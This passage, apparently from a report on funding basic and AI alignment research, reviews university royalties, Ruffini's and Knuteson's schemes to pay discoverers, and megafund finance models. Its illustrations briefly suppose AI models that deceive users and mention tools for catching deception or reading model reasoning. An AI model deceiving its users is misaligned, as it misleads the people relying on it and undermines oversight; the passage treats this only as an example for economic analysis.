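Universities and their supporters objected. The Bayh-Dole Coalition reported that 94% of its members expected the charge to make it hard for universities to keep up their licensing. The coalition polled opponents of the charge, but licensing offices that already lose money would probably have to cut something. Zhang reports that Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that the government already collects 20 times as much in taxes from university research parks as half the royalties would bring in. Some companies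 in those parks would pay tax wherever they were based, so the comparison overstates the universities' contribution, but Ezell is right that taxes are a cheaper way for the government to collect its return.

Congress had considered the same idea in 1980. The Senate's version of the act would have made universities repay some of the money after a windfall, but the final law left this out. In summer 2026, Woodson, a researcher on science policy, still described Lutnick's plan as a suggestion, not a policy (*Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?*, 2026). Woodson would prefer to charge start-ups in stages. A start-up would pay nothing until it had recovered its costs, then perhaps 5 to 10% of its profits until it had repaid the government's investment several times over. A company with very large sales, say over $500 million a year, would pay about 20% of its profits until the original patents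 expired. This would protect weak start-ups that a flat charge could put out of business, but someone would have to work out which profits came from which grant.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department planned to seek a return on federal money by demanding equity from seven technology companies in exchange for funding (Nitzberg (2026), in *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies*). Taking equity avoids the problem of tracing royalties, but it works only where there is a company to take a stake in.

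### Whether researchers respond to royalties

If royalties motivate scientists, a scheme that pays scientists a share could produce more useful inventions even without attracting investors. American universities give inventors very different shares of licence income. In *Incentives and Invention in Universities* (2008), Saul Lach and Mark Schankerman compared licence income at about 100 universities in the 1990s and found that those offering inventors a larger share earned more, after allowing for differences in size, quality and research funding. The effect was stronger at private universities. Scientists also appeared to respond to money for their laboratories, which would support WARF's decision to set aside 5% for the inventor's laboratory.

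A university that offers generous terms may differ in other ways, such as having a more businesslike culture. A reform in Norway provided a cleaner test. Until 2003, Norwegian professors owned their inventions outright, an arrangement known as the professor's privilege. The reform gave universities the rights and, typically, two-thirds of the income, leaving a third for the researcher. In *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege* (2018), Hans Hvide and Benjamin Jones compared university researchers with other Norwegians before and after the change. Researchers' rates of starting companies and of patenting both fell by about 50%, and the quality of the start-ups and patents also declined.

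Lisa Larrimore Ouellette and Andrew Tutt reached a different conclusion about the United States in *How Do Patent Incentives Affect University Researchers?* (2020). They collected the royalty policies of a larger group of universities, looked at what happened when those policies changed, and found no convincing evidence that a bigger share for researchers made a difference.

Both results could be right. Norwegian professors went from keeping everything to keeping a third, and also lost control over their inventions. Raising the inventor's share at an American university from 30 to 40% is a much smaller change, and most inventors will earn almost nothing either way. At Iowa's average of $24,000 per agreement, the extra ten percentage points would be worth $2,400, which is unlikely to change what many people choose to study.

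The Norwegian result is the stronger evidence that ownership matters, but it concerns patents and companies. A researcher who stops patenting may do as much basic research as before, or more. None of the three studies shows that royalties lead scientists to do more basic research.

### Who paid before there was any income

In these cases, income from finished inventions paid for later science, but nobody had financed the original basic research in the expectation of that income. Steenbock worked at a public university, and federal agencies paid for the research that Bayh-Dole covers. Cottrell's three partners risked their own money, but on a device for a known industrial problem, and they then gave away their rights. Investors would have to pay before anyone knows what the research will find, both in the schemes of Ruffini and Knuteson, which would pay discoverers from sales of later products,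 and in the pooled funds that spread money over many projects.

WARF funds research at the university and then licenses the resulting inventions, which one of its staff calls a "cycle of innovation" in PBS Wisconsin's *Steenbock and the Patenting of University Science*. This does not make it an exception, because it gives the money as grants, which researchers do not have to repay if they invent nothing, and it relies on stocks, bonds and other investments to keep its endowment growing.

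Private investors usually pay to turn an idea into a business after public money has paid to find out whether it works. NYU's article, which argues for supporting start-ups, says that venture capitalists have historically been very reluctant to take scientific risks, and that a single academic invention can receive over $6 million in federal grants before they invest.

New York City recently agreed to fund university laboratories in return for a share of later revenue. *Mamdani Unveils New Model for Tech Transfer* (Custer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the city awarded New York University $29.2 million towards a quantum technology laboratory, in return for seats on the laboratory's executive board and part of the revenue from its technologies. The university is adding $255 million. In November the city promised Vanderbilt University $15.8 million for two engineering laboratories, in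 return for a share of revenue from whatever they invent over ten years. Several experts told Custer they had not seen a city do this before, though charities, private donors and state agencies often make similar deals with universities.

These agreements are too new to have earned anything, and the laboratories will work on technologies that companies could sell. The city also benefits if this work creates jobs and tax revenue, so it can accept a lower return than a pension fund could.

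The closest historical case of funding basic research in the hope of patent income may be the cyclotron. According to Maurer, the Research Corporation backed Lawrence because it hoped to collect enough cyclotron patents to make a cheap substitute for radium and corner the market in medical isotopes, the radioactive materials used by doctors. The foundation's own history mentions only grants, and describes how it borrowed money in 1931 to move the machine's magnet. The cyclotron worked, but if Maurer is right, the plan to corner the market failed because the wartime atomic bomb programme made isotopes plentiful. No investor lost money, since the foundation had no outside shareholders by then.

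## Proposals to pay discoverers from the sales of later products

Patents reward people who invent something useful, but they usually give nothing to the scientist whose discovery made the invention possible. In 1923 Francesco Ruffini, an Italian jurist and senator, proposed that companies pay scientists a royalty on products that use their discoveries. In 2011 the physicist Bruce Knuteson proposed a levy on the revenue of all companies, with a formula for dividing the money among researchers and their investors. Neither proposal became law.

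### Ruffini's "scientific property"

The League of Nations set up a Committee on Intellectual Cooperation in 1922, with Albert Einstein and Marie Curie among its members. A French union of intellectual workers persuaded the committee to consider whether scientists should own their discoveries (Galvez-Behar, 2011, *The Propertisation of Science*).

Ruffini (1923), in *Report on Scientific Property*, pointed out that the inventor of a new rubber heel could make a fortune from a patent and a composer could live on copyright, while a scientist whose discovery benefited everyone had no legal claim to anything. The First World War had killed many young scientists and rising prices were pushing others into better-paid work, and Ruffini thought the prospect of an income might bring recruits back to the laboratories. France had recently given artists a share of the price whenever someone resold their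 work at a public sale, and Ruffini wanted a similar right for scientists.

The report ends with a draft convention for governments to sign. The convention would protect anyone who demonstrates a previously unknown law, principle, substance or property of matter or living things. The protection would last for the scientist's life plus 50 years. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in the 1880s and died in 1894, so under these terms his family could have collected royalties from the radio industry until 1944.

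Under Ruffini's draft, a scientist cannot stop a company from using their discovery commercially but can demand a royalty. If they disagree about the amount, a court decides, preferably with help from scientific experts. To qualify, the scientist has to show that the discovery received enough publicity, for example in a scientific journal. The draft has no terms for investors because Ruffini meant the money for scientists and their families.

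John Wigmore, an American law professor who advised the committee, saw a problem with this. He imagined that pig breeders had successfully crossed two breeds for 50 years, and that a biologist then discovered the law of heredity that explained their success. He thought nobody would accept that every breeder now owed the biologist a royalty. Ruffini agreed, and the draft gives nothing for a discovery that only explains what industry already does. Under that rule, researchers who worked out why RLHF makes chatbots more helpful would earn nothing from chatbots already on sale.

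Leonardo Torres Quevedo, a Spanish member of the committee, suggested instead that patent owners hand over a fixed part of their profits, perhaps 30%, in return for lower patent fees and exemption from some legal obligations. A tribunal of experts would divide the money between laboratories and the people whose ideas the patents used. Companies would know the charge in advance, and scientists would argue with each other over the money instead of suing manufacturers.

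Ruffini disliked this because it resembled a prize, and prizes reminded him of charity. He wanted payment to depend on what each discovery earned. But he accepted that this was impossible for discoveries that help society as a whole and no industry in particular, such as those in higher mathematics. He thought the state should pay for these, perhaps from a small charge on inventions whose patents had expired. This exception is large, because much basic research also benefits no particular industry.

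### Why the plan failed

The League sent the report to its member governments. About thirty replied, and only ten were in favour (Galvez-Behar, 2022, *Fruitful failure*). At the end of 1927 a group of experts began work on a less ambitious draft. About forty countries responded to it, and more than two-thirds of them rejected it too. Interest faded in the early 1930s, although UNESCO returned to the subject in 1946.

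Many critics doubted that anyone could decide who had made a discovery. Ruffini had expected this objection and replied that courts already settled such questions. When Edison's lawyers defended the patent on the electric lamp, they faced 74 earlier claims, and experts dismissed nine-tenths of them almost immediately. An Italian court had divided the credit for the opera *Cavalleria Rusticana* among the composer, the librettist and the original playwright.

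An opera usually has only a few authors, though, and they are easier to identify than the people behind a discovery. *Gene Patents, Drug Prices, and Scientific Research* (Duan, 2020) reports that Edward Rogers, a Chicago lawyer who led an American committee on the plan and at first supported it, asked whether electricity had been discovered by Franklin, Ampère, Ohm or whoever made the first Leyden jar. Cesare Vivante, an Italian professor of commercial law, thought it was impossible to put a value on the link between a theory and a product. *«Il manque un anneau a la chaine»* (Fusar Poli, 2015), which describes the Italian debate, adds the related objection that many discoveries overlap and contribute to a single product.

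Companies were more worried about bills they could not foresee. A manufacturer might launch a product and learn years later that it owed royalties to the heirs of a scientist it had never heard of. At a meeting in January 1926, a representative of Italian industry warned that the plan would create worrying uncertainty. The League's economic advisers then asked for insurance against such claims, but insurers set their prices from past claims, and there were none. An Italian group designed a consortium of insurers to spread the cost over the whole economy, but never settled what risk the consortium would insure.

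Critics also objected to the claims themselves. A former chief clerk of the US Patent Office argued that a patent must define an invention's limits, but nobody can define how far a scientific discovery reaches. In 1934 a report for the American Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that scientists did not need the incentive and that trying to enforce such rights would turn the public against them. The US National Research Council's members were almost unanimous that the idea was not feasible.

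Vivante also feared that scientists would keep their discoveries secret. This objection looks weaker than the others, because scientists could claim payment under the draft only for discoveries they had made public.

Duan tells this history to argue against a 2019 proposal to widen what Americans can patent, and so has a reason to emphasize the failure. But the votes were clear, and Rogers, who had wanted the plan to work, changed his mind too. By 1931 he was advising against it and thought getting scientific property right might take a hundred years or more, according to the R Street Institute's *A Century-Old Debate Over Science Patents Is Repeating Itself Today*.

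Most of these problems came from letting each scientist make a separate claim of unknown size against each company. Torres Quevedo's fixed charge would have removed the uncertainty for companies, but he left the hardest task, dividing the money, to a panel of experts.

### Knuteson's levy and formula

Knuteson (2011), in *Capitalist Science*, proposed a fixed charge and a rule for dividing it. Congress would pass a law taxing companies' revenue at about 1%, starting about ten years later so that investors had time to fund research before the first payments. Knuteson calculated that the tax would distribute $200 billion a year if the American economy produced $20 trillion a year by then. It would probably raise more, because companies sell to each other and their combined revenue exceeds the country's output. A product that passed through several companies would also be taxed several times.

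The government would run a free public database of scientific hypotheses, each with a probability of being true. A researcher would publish by changing a probability and attaching a paper that explains the change. No one would review the paper beforehand.

Before testing a new idea, a researcher would enter it in the database with a suggested starting probability that everyone could see. For two weeks, other people could bid their own probabilities, which would stay hidden until the auction ended. The starting probability would be the geometric mean of all the bids, which for four bids is the fourth root of their product.

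The researcher wants a low starting figure because they earn more if it rises further later. Bidders who find the idea more plausible have a reason to push the figure up. If a product eventually depends on the idea, those who bid below the average pay those who bid above it.

When a company sells a product, it has to list the hypotheses that must be true, or false, for the product to work as intended. It pays its 1%, and each researcher's part of that money depends on how far they moved the probability in the right direction:

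payment = 1% of sales × log10(new probability ÷ old probability) ÷ total gain

The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Making a hypothesis ten times as probable counts as 1 unit, and making it a hundred times as probable counts as 2. The total gain is the sum of the units for all the hypotheses the product needs. If one team raises a probability from 1% to 10% and another raises it from 10% to nearly 100%, each earns 1 unit, and one team doing both would earn 2. Researchers therefore gain nothing by splitting one result into several papers.

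Researchers who move a probability in the wrong direction would owe money under the same formula. Claims would expire 50 years after publication, but investors could sell them to each other before then, so nobody would have to wait decades to be paid. Government-funded research would not qualify. Charity-funded research apparently would, so a charity could collect the payments and spend them on new grants, as Cottrell's foundation did with the income from its patents.

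### The cancer example

Knuteson illustrates the scheme with a fictional cancer treatment that sells $4.2 billion in a year, from which the levy raises $42 million. The treatment depends on three hypotheses: that various cancers share a certain feature, that a certain kind of substance can alter this feature, and that a treatment using such a substance can stop cancer cells from multiplying.

| Researcher | Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability after | Gain | Payment |
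|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | Shared feature | 0.000206 | 0.03 | 2.2 | $8.8 million |
| Mary | Shared feature | 0.03 | 0.9999999 | 1.5 | $6.2 million |
| Kathy | Substance alters it | 0.00000728 | 0.9999999 | 5.1 | $20.9 million |
| Sarah | Treatment works | 0.0299 | 0.999 | 1.5 | $6.2 million |

The total gain is 10.3, so each unit is worth about $4.1 million. Kathy's employer receives $20.9 million, nearly half the money, because almost nobody had expected the result. A fifth researcher, Anne, wrongly thinks she has found an error in Mary's work and lowers the probability slightly, so she owes about $200.

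Mary had the original idea and did the decisive study, but earns less than Dawn, Mary's former roommate, who works at a rival company and published a quick, rough analysis first. Dawn's result left the hypothesis with a 3% chance of being true, which is far too low to justify developing a drug. Dawn still earns more under the formula because that result made the hypothesis 146 times as probable, and Mary's study could only make it another 33 times as probable. To qualify for payment, Mary had to announce the idea before testing it, so rivals learned what to work on.

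Someone could also earn a lot without doing any research. In the auction on Kathy's hypothesis, one bidder suggested a probability of 0.0004, about 55 times the final average, and made $7.1 million. That was more than Mary made by proving that the cancers share a feature. Another bidder was too pessimistic and lost $6.3 million. Knuteson regards this bidding as a useful market in scientific judgement.

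The total also depends on how researchers word their hypotheses, because Knuteson adds up the gains as if the hypotheses were independent. Suppose a team expects a new method to catch ten kinds of deception by AI models. It could register a separate hypothesis for each kind before testing any of them. If each started at 1% and the method worked, the team would have 20 units instead of the 2 for a single hypothesis, and everyone else who contributed to the product would receive less.

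### Knuteson's answers to objections

Knuteson stresses that these researchers, unlike patent holders, would have no right to stop anyone from using their findings. They would only have a claim on part of the revenue. This matters for safety because a struggling developer may skip a safety method to avoid a royalty. Under the levy, a company pays 1% whether or not it uses the method, so using another finding costs nothing extra. Arrow's objection that charging for information reduces its use would therefore mostly not apply.

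Knuteson argues that private money would not make science more secretive, because researchers would have to publish to be paid. He denies that the levy would be a tax rise, since the government would pass all the money on to private investors and could reduce its own spending on science. He concedes that companies would presumably pass most of the cost on to consumers through higher prices. He says investors would value a claim on sales decades away as they already value shares in IBM, "with difficulty".

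Investors would also have to trust a future Congress to collect the money. Knuteson argues that a new research industry would grow in expectation of the levy, and that politicians would not want to destroy its jobs. That could protect an established levy, but the first investors would have to commit money before the jobs existed. He would pay researchers from another country only if that country taxed its own companies in the same way.

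He would discourage exaggeration by making researchers pay when they are wrong. Suppose the database gives a hypothesis a 10% chance and a new study justifies 80%. A researcher who publishes 80% gains 0.90 units if the hypothesis is true. If it is false, the researcher owes 0.65 units, because the study lowered the probability of the correct answer from 90% to 20%. With an 80% chance that the hypothesis is true, the average gain is 0.59. Publishing 99% instead would gain 1.00 or lose 1.95, for an average gain of only 0.41, so the researcher earns more on average by reporting the honest figure.

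However, this calculation assumes that products that depend on the hypothesis being false would earn as much as products that depend on it being true. Knuteson states this assumption, but it would often be wrong. For example, a company might sell an AI system that relies on a method for detecting deception, but hardly anyone would sell a product that works only because the method fails. If the method did fail, there would be no sales from which to calculate a penalty, and a researcher who had exaggerated would owe nothing. Without the penalty, a researcher would earn an average of 0.80 units by publishing 99% and 0.72 by publishing 80%.

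A critic who correctly showed that the method does not work would earn nothing, because no product would depend on its failure, and a critic who turned out to be wrong would owe money, as Anne did. Knuteson expects traders to search the database for mistaken probabilities and profit by correcting them, but in this case they would have no reason to. The scheme would therefore encourage overconfidence about safety methods in particular.

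### What the levy would raise from AI

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. A 1% levy would have raised $170 million that quarter, or $680 million over a year at the same level of revenue. That is nearly twice what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025, although most of the money would probably go to findings that make models more capable.

The company would owe the levy whether or not it was profitable. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so Torres Quevedo's charge on profits would have raised nothing. Knuteson's levy would have increased the loss to $737 million, unless Anthropic had raised its prices.

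Suppose one alignment finding made a hypothesis ten times as probable, for a gain of 1 unit, and all the findings behind Anthropic's products had a total gain of 10. The finding would receive $17 million for the quarter. This split is only an illustration, because nobody has listed the findings that a modern language model depends on or recorded how probable each one seemed beforehand. A model probably depends on many more findings than an invented cancer drug. If the total gain were 1,000, the same finding would receive $170,000.

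Long-established knowledge would not reduce the payments for new findings much. Knuteson notes that Newton's law of gravity would enter the database with a probability close to 100%, so nobody could earn anything by confirming it. If the levy began today, the same would apply to most of the mathematics and computer science behind AI. The people who made those earlier findings, including the researchers who developed RLHF, would receive nothing.

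Several important kinds of safety work would earn little or nothing. For example, if researchers discover that a model deceives its users and the developer cancels it, there are no sales and therefore no levy to pay them from. Even if the developer fixes the problem and releases the model, the payment may go only to the people who made the repair, because the product depends on the repair and not on the fault the researchers found.

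A test that confirms what people expected would also earn little. Suppose everyone is 90% sure that a safeguard works, and a careful study raises this to 99%. That cuts the chance of failure by nine-tenths, which could be extremely valuable if failure would be a disaster. But the study gains only 0.04 units, or about $700,000 at the illustration's $17 million per unit. A second study that raised the figure to 99.9% would earn only about $67,000, though it cut the remaining risk by the same proportion. The formula rewards surprising results, but a lot of safety work consists of removing the last doubts about something that probably works.

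Some alignment research, such as work on supervising models much more capable than their supervisors, is for systems that do not exist yet. The researchers would earn nothing until a company sold such a system. The 50-year limit allows enough time for that, and investors could sell their claims in the meantime, but buyers would pay little for a claim on a product that might never appear. Knuteson acknowledges that scientists would lose out under his scheme if their work has little chance of leading to interesting technologies within a young person's lifetime.

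The levy would pay surprisingly well for research that explains how existing models work. Knuteson's test is whether a hypothesis has to be true for the product to function, regardless of whether the company knew about it. The pig breeders would therefore have to pay Wigmore's biologist after all. Researchers who discovered the internal mechanism that lets a model follow instructions could collect money from sales of a model already on the market, because it would not work if the mechanism were different. This might bring investment into basic research on neural networks, but it would also pay people for explanations that no developer ever used.

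### Who decides what a product needs

Each company would list the findings behind its own products. Knuteson argues companies would have no reason to cheat, because they lose 1% of their revenue whatever they list, and a wrong list could lead to an expensive dispute. An administrative agency would settle these disputes, which he expects to be rare.

In the cancer example, researchers behind two other hypotheses complain that the company has left them out. The agency rejects their claims because the treatment could plausibly work even if both hypotheses were false. This test would exclude many alignment methods. A developer that uses one technique to make its model refuse dangerous requests could often use another instead, and would say that its product depends on neither. Checking this might mean retraining the model without the technique, which for a large model would cost far more than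 most claims are worth.

The result would also depend on what "work as intended" means. A method that prevents a chatbot from helping to design a weapon is unnecessary if the developer intends only to sell a helpful chatbot, but it may qualify if the developer intends to sell a safe one. Knuteson leaves that definition to the company and the agency, so a developer could exclude most safety research by describing its product narrowly.

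A developer with its own safety team would have a reason to cheat, because it could list that team's findings and pay part of the levy to itself. Outside researchers could object, but they would need to know how the developer had trained its model, and developers keep much of that secret. Knuteson wants every payment published on the web. This would show rivals which findings a company considered essential, so developers would prefer short, uninformative lists. An investor in a small alignment laboratory might be unable to prove that a product worth billions of dollars depends on the laboratory's work.

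## What investors would need to earn from a pool of research projects

Most research projects fail, so an investor who backs only one will usually lose the money, even with a firm legal claim on later sales. A pool of projects is safer because a few successes can pay for the failures. In 2012 the financial economists Jose-Maria Fernandez, Roger Stein and Andrew Lo proposed a "megafund" for cancer drugs, which would hold billions of dollars' worth of projects and borrow much of the money to fund them.

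### How a megafund works

Their simplest example is a drug that costs $200 million, takes ten years to develop and has a 5% chance of success. A successful drug earns $2 billion a year for another ten years, until its patent runs out. Investors value later money less, so that income, discounted at 10% a year, is worth $12.3 billion when sales begin.

Each project has a 5% chance of bringing in $12.3 billion and a 95% chance of losing the investor's whole investment. The average payout after ten years is therefore $615 million, about three times the project's cost, which is equivalent to a return of 11.9% a year.

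Now suppose a fund backs 150 of these projects for $30 billion. It can expect seven or eight successes, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 2,200. The average return is still 11.9%, but the standard deviation, which measures how much results typically differ from the average, drops from 423% to 35%. If the projects are independent, pooling them divides the standard deviation by the square root of their number, which is about 12 for 150 projects.

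This lets the megafund borrow. A company with one drug can't sell bonds, because it would fail to repay them 95% of the time. The megafund could promise bondholders $24.6 billion after ten years, which two successes would cover. The chance of fewer than two is 0.4%, about the same as the historical failure rate of the safest corporate bonds. At the interest rate on such bonds in 2012, investors would pay $16.8 billion for that promise, and shareholders would put in the other $13.2 billion.

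The fund repays the bondholders first, and shareholders keep whatever is left. *Can Financial Engineering Cure Cancer?* (Fagnan, Fernandez and colleagues, 2013) puts the shareholders' expected return at 17.8% a year. The original proposal's figure of 21.5% leaves out the cost of repaying the bonds.

Fernandez, Stein and Lo also ran a more realistic simulation, based on 733 cancer compounds that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2011. One simulated fund bought drugs before or during phase 1, the first round of tests in people, and sold them when they reached phase 2. The other bought drugs in phase 2 and tried to take them to approval.

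| | Early-stage fund | Late-stage fund |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Projects | 200 | 100 |
| Average annual return to shareholders | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| The same without borrowing | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Interest on safer and riskier bonds | 5% and 8% | 5% and 8% |
| Riskier bonds repaid in full | 99.1% of runs | 99.4% of runs |

Venture capitalists usually want more than this, but the proposal was aimed at pension funds and insurers, which have far more money. In 2012, American public pension funds typically aimed for 8% a year. *The Health of Nations Fund* (Cho, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used about 9% as the return that investors in drug development require. An alignment fund would probably need to offer about 10%, because it would have no record of past successes.

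### What has followed

Most of the work since 2012 has been further simulation, covering rare diseases, brain cancer, opioid addiction and other conditions. Fernandez, Lo and Stein wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About Megafunds* (2015) that Lo had no plan to launch a fund. They named companies such as Royalty Pharma, which then managed $8 billion, as the nearest existing businesses. Royalty Pharma buys royalties on approved drugs and drugs in the last stage of trials. Its success shows that investors will pay for royalties once a product is nearly certain, but basic research is much less certain.

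Cho and colleagues' real-world example is the Global Health Investment Fund, which started in 2013 with $108 million of public, charitable and private money. It invests in about a dozen companies working on late-stage drugs, vaccines and tests for diseases of poorer countries, and it protects investors against part of their losses. The products it has supported have reached hundreds of millions of people. That is a good record for a charity, but it isn't evidence of what a pension fund would earn from a megafund. The fund is also less than a hundredth the size of the $12.5 billion megafund that Cho and colleagues propose.

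Their proposed fund spreads its money over eight areas of medicine and four stages of development. It also puts $2.4 billion into royalties on drugs already on sale, which help to pay the bondholders while the other projects are still in development. In their simulations, shareholders earn an average of 12.0% a year, or 8.4% if the fund doesn't borrow, and about 25 drugs win approval. An alignment fund would struggle to find any steady royalties to buy.

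### The share investors would need

In these models the fund collects all or most of what a successful drug is worth. In the cancer simulation, for example, it owns 85% of each drug. An alignment method might be worth just as much to the world and earn its investors far less, since developers can often copy it or use another method instead. If *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of a success, *s* the share of that value investors collect, *c* the cost and *T* the number of years they wait, then

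annual return = (*p* × *V* × *s* ÷ *c*)^(1/*T*) − 1

Here are the results for a project with the same cost, odds, value and delay as the cancer drug:

| Share of the value collected | Average amount back per $1 | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.08 | 11.9% |
| 84% | $2.59 | 10.0% |
| 50% | $1.54 | 4.4% |
| 33% | $1.01 | 0.1% |
| 10% | $0.31 | −11.1% |
| 2% | $0.06 | −24.3% |

Investors need about 33% of the value to get their money back and about 84% to earn 10% a year. Estimates of the share that inventors in general collect range from half to about 2%, and basic research should be near the bottom of that range. Pooling projects makes the return more predictable but doesn't change the average, so a fund of 150 projects that collected 10% of the value would be fairly certain to lose two-thirds of its money.

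One advantage of alignment research over drug development is its much lower cost. Grants in the first round of the UK's Alignment Project averaged £450,000, or about $600,000. A pool of 150 such projects would cost $90 million, less than the Global Health Investment Fund raised, so investors could spread the risk without a megafund.

With a 5% chance of success and a ten-year wait, each success would have to bring investors $31 million for the fund to earn 10% a year. Five developers could split that for about $6 million each, a small sum for the largest of them, but it would be difficult to get them to pay at all. For comparison, a University of Iowa licence earns about $24,000 a year. The 5% figure comes from drug development, and nobody knows how many alignment projects would produce something a developer would pay for. If the rate were 1%, each success would have to earn $156 million.

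### Projects that fail together

The fall in standard deviation from 423% to 35% depends on the projects being independent, so that one failure makes another no more likely. Correlation measures how closely results move together, from 0 for independent projects to 1 for projects that always succeed or fail together. For *n* projects with a correlation of *r* between each pair,

standard deviation of the pool = standard deviation of one project × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*)

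With 150 projects and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the standard deviation of the pool's return is 138%, four times the figure for independent projects. Adding more projects would barely reduce it, since even an infinite number would leave it at 134%.

Bondholders would also be worse off if the projects' results were correlated. Fagnan and colleagues calculated how large the fund would have to be if one common influence acted on every project with a strength of 10%, which is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.03 between the results. To keep the same chance of at least two successes, the fund would need 600 projects and $120 billion, four times as much as before. If it stayed at 150 projects, it would fail to repay its bonds in full about one time in ten, instead of one time in 250.

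A government or charity could guarantee the bonds, which Fagnan and colleagues recommend as a cheap way to attract investors. They estimate that guaranteeing the whole $24.6 billion would have an expected cost of $57 million if the projects were independent. With the 10% common influence, the expected cost rises to about $1.6 billion, so a guarantor who wrongly assumed independence would face nearly 30 times the expected loss it had assumed.

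Alignment projects have much more in common than a cancer drug and an eye drug do, so they are more likely to fail together. Tools that check a model by reading its written reasoning would all lose their value if developers switched to models that reason without writing anything down. A new way of building models could do the same to methods that depend on the internal structure of today's models. The projects would also share a handful of customers, so nearly all of them would suffer if one large developer stopped paying for outside methods. A court ruling that such methods can't be patented would also hurt nearly all the projects.

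A fund manager could reduce the problem by backing methods for different kinds of models, so that a change that ruined some projects would make others more valuable. But this wouldn't protect the fund from losing its customers or legal rights.

The effect of correlation also depends on the odds of success. In *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, Lo and Siah simulated a $575 million fund with 23 drugs for rare diseases, each with roughly a 29% chance of getting through phase 2. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.4 cut the shareholders' average annual return only slightly, from 11.9% to 10.3%, but raised their chance of losing money from 10.9% to 24.4%. Their chance of earning more than 25% a year also rose, from 7% to 20%, because correlated projects succeed together as well as fail together.

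Lo and Siah found no historical estimates of the correlation between drug projects and assumed 0.2 in their main results. Alignment research has nothing comparable to drug companies' decades of trial records, so any estimate of the correlation between alignment projects would be a guess. Investors who have to guess will usually demand a higher return or refuse to lend.

### The Alzheimer's fund

In 2014 Lo and three colleagues tested whether a megafund could pay for Alzheimer's drugs. They listed 64 possible treatments. Each would cost $600 million, including $100 million for basic research, so all 64 would cost $38.4 billion. Each would take 13 years to develop and, like the cancer drug, would be worth $12.3 billion if it worked.

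Two of the authors, both experts on the disease, gave most projects at most a 5% chance of success and the best ones no more than 15%. They also expected many to fail together. For example, twelve of the projects were antibodies against the same protein, amyloid, and half a dozen large trials based on the theory that amyloid causes the disease had already failed.

With these estimates, investors would lose an average of 14.3% a year, and there would be a 13% chance that no drug would reach an application for approval. The simulation averages the annual returns of all its runs and counts a complete loss as −100% a year, which is harsher than the formula above. But even the formula gives a return of only 0.2% a year at a 5% chance of success, and that assumes investors collect everything. American regulators have since approved drugs that target amyloid, so the odds may now be better.

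The public would gain far more than private investors from the same research. A treatment that delayed the disease by five years would save Medicare and Medicaid, the American government's main health programmes, about $1.5 trillion over 30 years. Allowing for the chance that every project fails, taxpayers would earn an average of 16% a year on the $38.4 billion over that period, or 10.6% if the treatment only slowed the disease. MIT News quoted Lo as saying that with a need this urgent, "you're going to be able to recoup your costs and then some". This is true of the government but not of a private fund, which can't charge for the nursing care that patients no longer need.

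Lo and colleagues therefore recommended that the government guarantee the fund's debt, lengthen patents on effective Alzheimer's drugs from 20 to 30 years, or start the patent term when a drug goes on sale. They also wanted more public money for basic research, because they considered its results too uncertain in timing and commercial value to justify private investment. Lo helped invent the megafund, so his judgment is strong evidence against using one to finance basic research.

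Most of the value of alignment research likewise comes from preventing harm, but a government would find the savings even harder to count. It already pays for the care of Alzheimer's patients and would see that spending fall, whereas it has no existing spending on an AI disaster that might have happened.

### How long investors would wait

A long delay lowers the annual return and can also use up the patent's term. Kellogg Insight describes how Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor followed the influence of basic research on inventions by tracing citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. Of the articles with at least one citation, 80% eventually led to a patent, typically through a chain of two to four citations. When a patent cited an article directly, the article had appeared an average of 6.7 years before the patent application. For articles further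 back in the chain, the delay reached nearly 20 years.

Some measured delays are shorter. *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (Science|Business, 2023) reports that papers funded by the European Research Council took 3.7 years on average to be cited in a patent application. But the projects dated from 2007 to 2016, and only 40% of them had been cited. The average can't yet include papers that will take 20 years to be cited, so the true average delay is longer.

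A drug then needs another 10 to 13 years to reach patients. Suppose investors patent a basic discovery when it is published, another inventor files a patent that builds on it about seven years later, and the resulting drug goes on sale ten years after that. The original patent would have three years left. Waiting 17 years for three years of sales, instead of ten years for ten years of sales, would cut the return in the cancer example from 11.9% to 1.3% a year. If development took 13 years, the original patent would expire just as sales began. A discovery further back in the chain would lose its protection before anyone filed the later patent. Ruffini's and Knuteson's schemes avoid this problem because their claims last for at least 50 years.

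AI methods can reach customers faster than drugs, since software needs no clinical trials. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the modern form of RLHF in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with RLHF, in 2022. If investors in the cancer example had to wait only five years, they would earn 25% a year if they received the whole value, and they would need 52% of it, rather than 84%, to earn 10% a year. They would still need 33% to break even on average, however short the wait.

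AI methods may also go out of date faster. Suppose a method reaches products after three years and earns $2 billion a year for only three years before a new kind of model replaces it. It would then be worth $5 billion when sales begin, instead of $12.3 billion. Even investors who collected all of that value would earn 7.5% a year, and they would need 80% of it to break even. Short delays therefore help investors most when a method stays useful from one generation of models to the next.

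### Other ways to pool research

Fernandez and colleagues, who invented the megafund, think a fund could in principle finance earlier-stage research, but it would need many more projects, each costing less, to get the same number of successes. They also suggest that a fund could give a university a fixed amount for research every year in return for a share of the royalties on whatever came out of it. The fund would then not have to guess which laboratory will make the discovery.

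A fund that paid for all research at American universities and took every royalty would probably get back less than 4 cents on the dollar, judging by the universities' past licence income. This slightly understates the return, because today's royalties come from older research that cost less, but correcting for that would not produce a profit.

Savona, Alberini and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Framework for a New Research Ecosystem*, propose funds that would combine very risky research with less risky "backup" projects and government bonds. The safer investments would provide a reserve, so that promising projects didn't stop halfway for lack of money. They accept that this lowers the average return, and that some research is so unlikely to succeed that only a government or a similar body can fund it. They think Alzheimer's research is unsuitable for research-backed bonds because it fails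 too often and offers too few different approaches.

If research is profitable on average, combining it with safer investments can make it less frightening to investors. A fund that put half its money into the cancer projects and half into government bonds paying 4% a year would earn about 8.6% a year, with much less risk than the projects alone. But if investors collected only 10% of the projects' value, they would earn more by holding only bonds, and the money they put into research would in effect be a donation.

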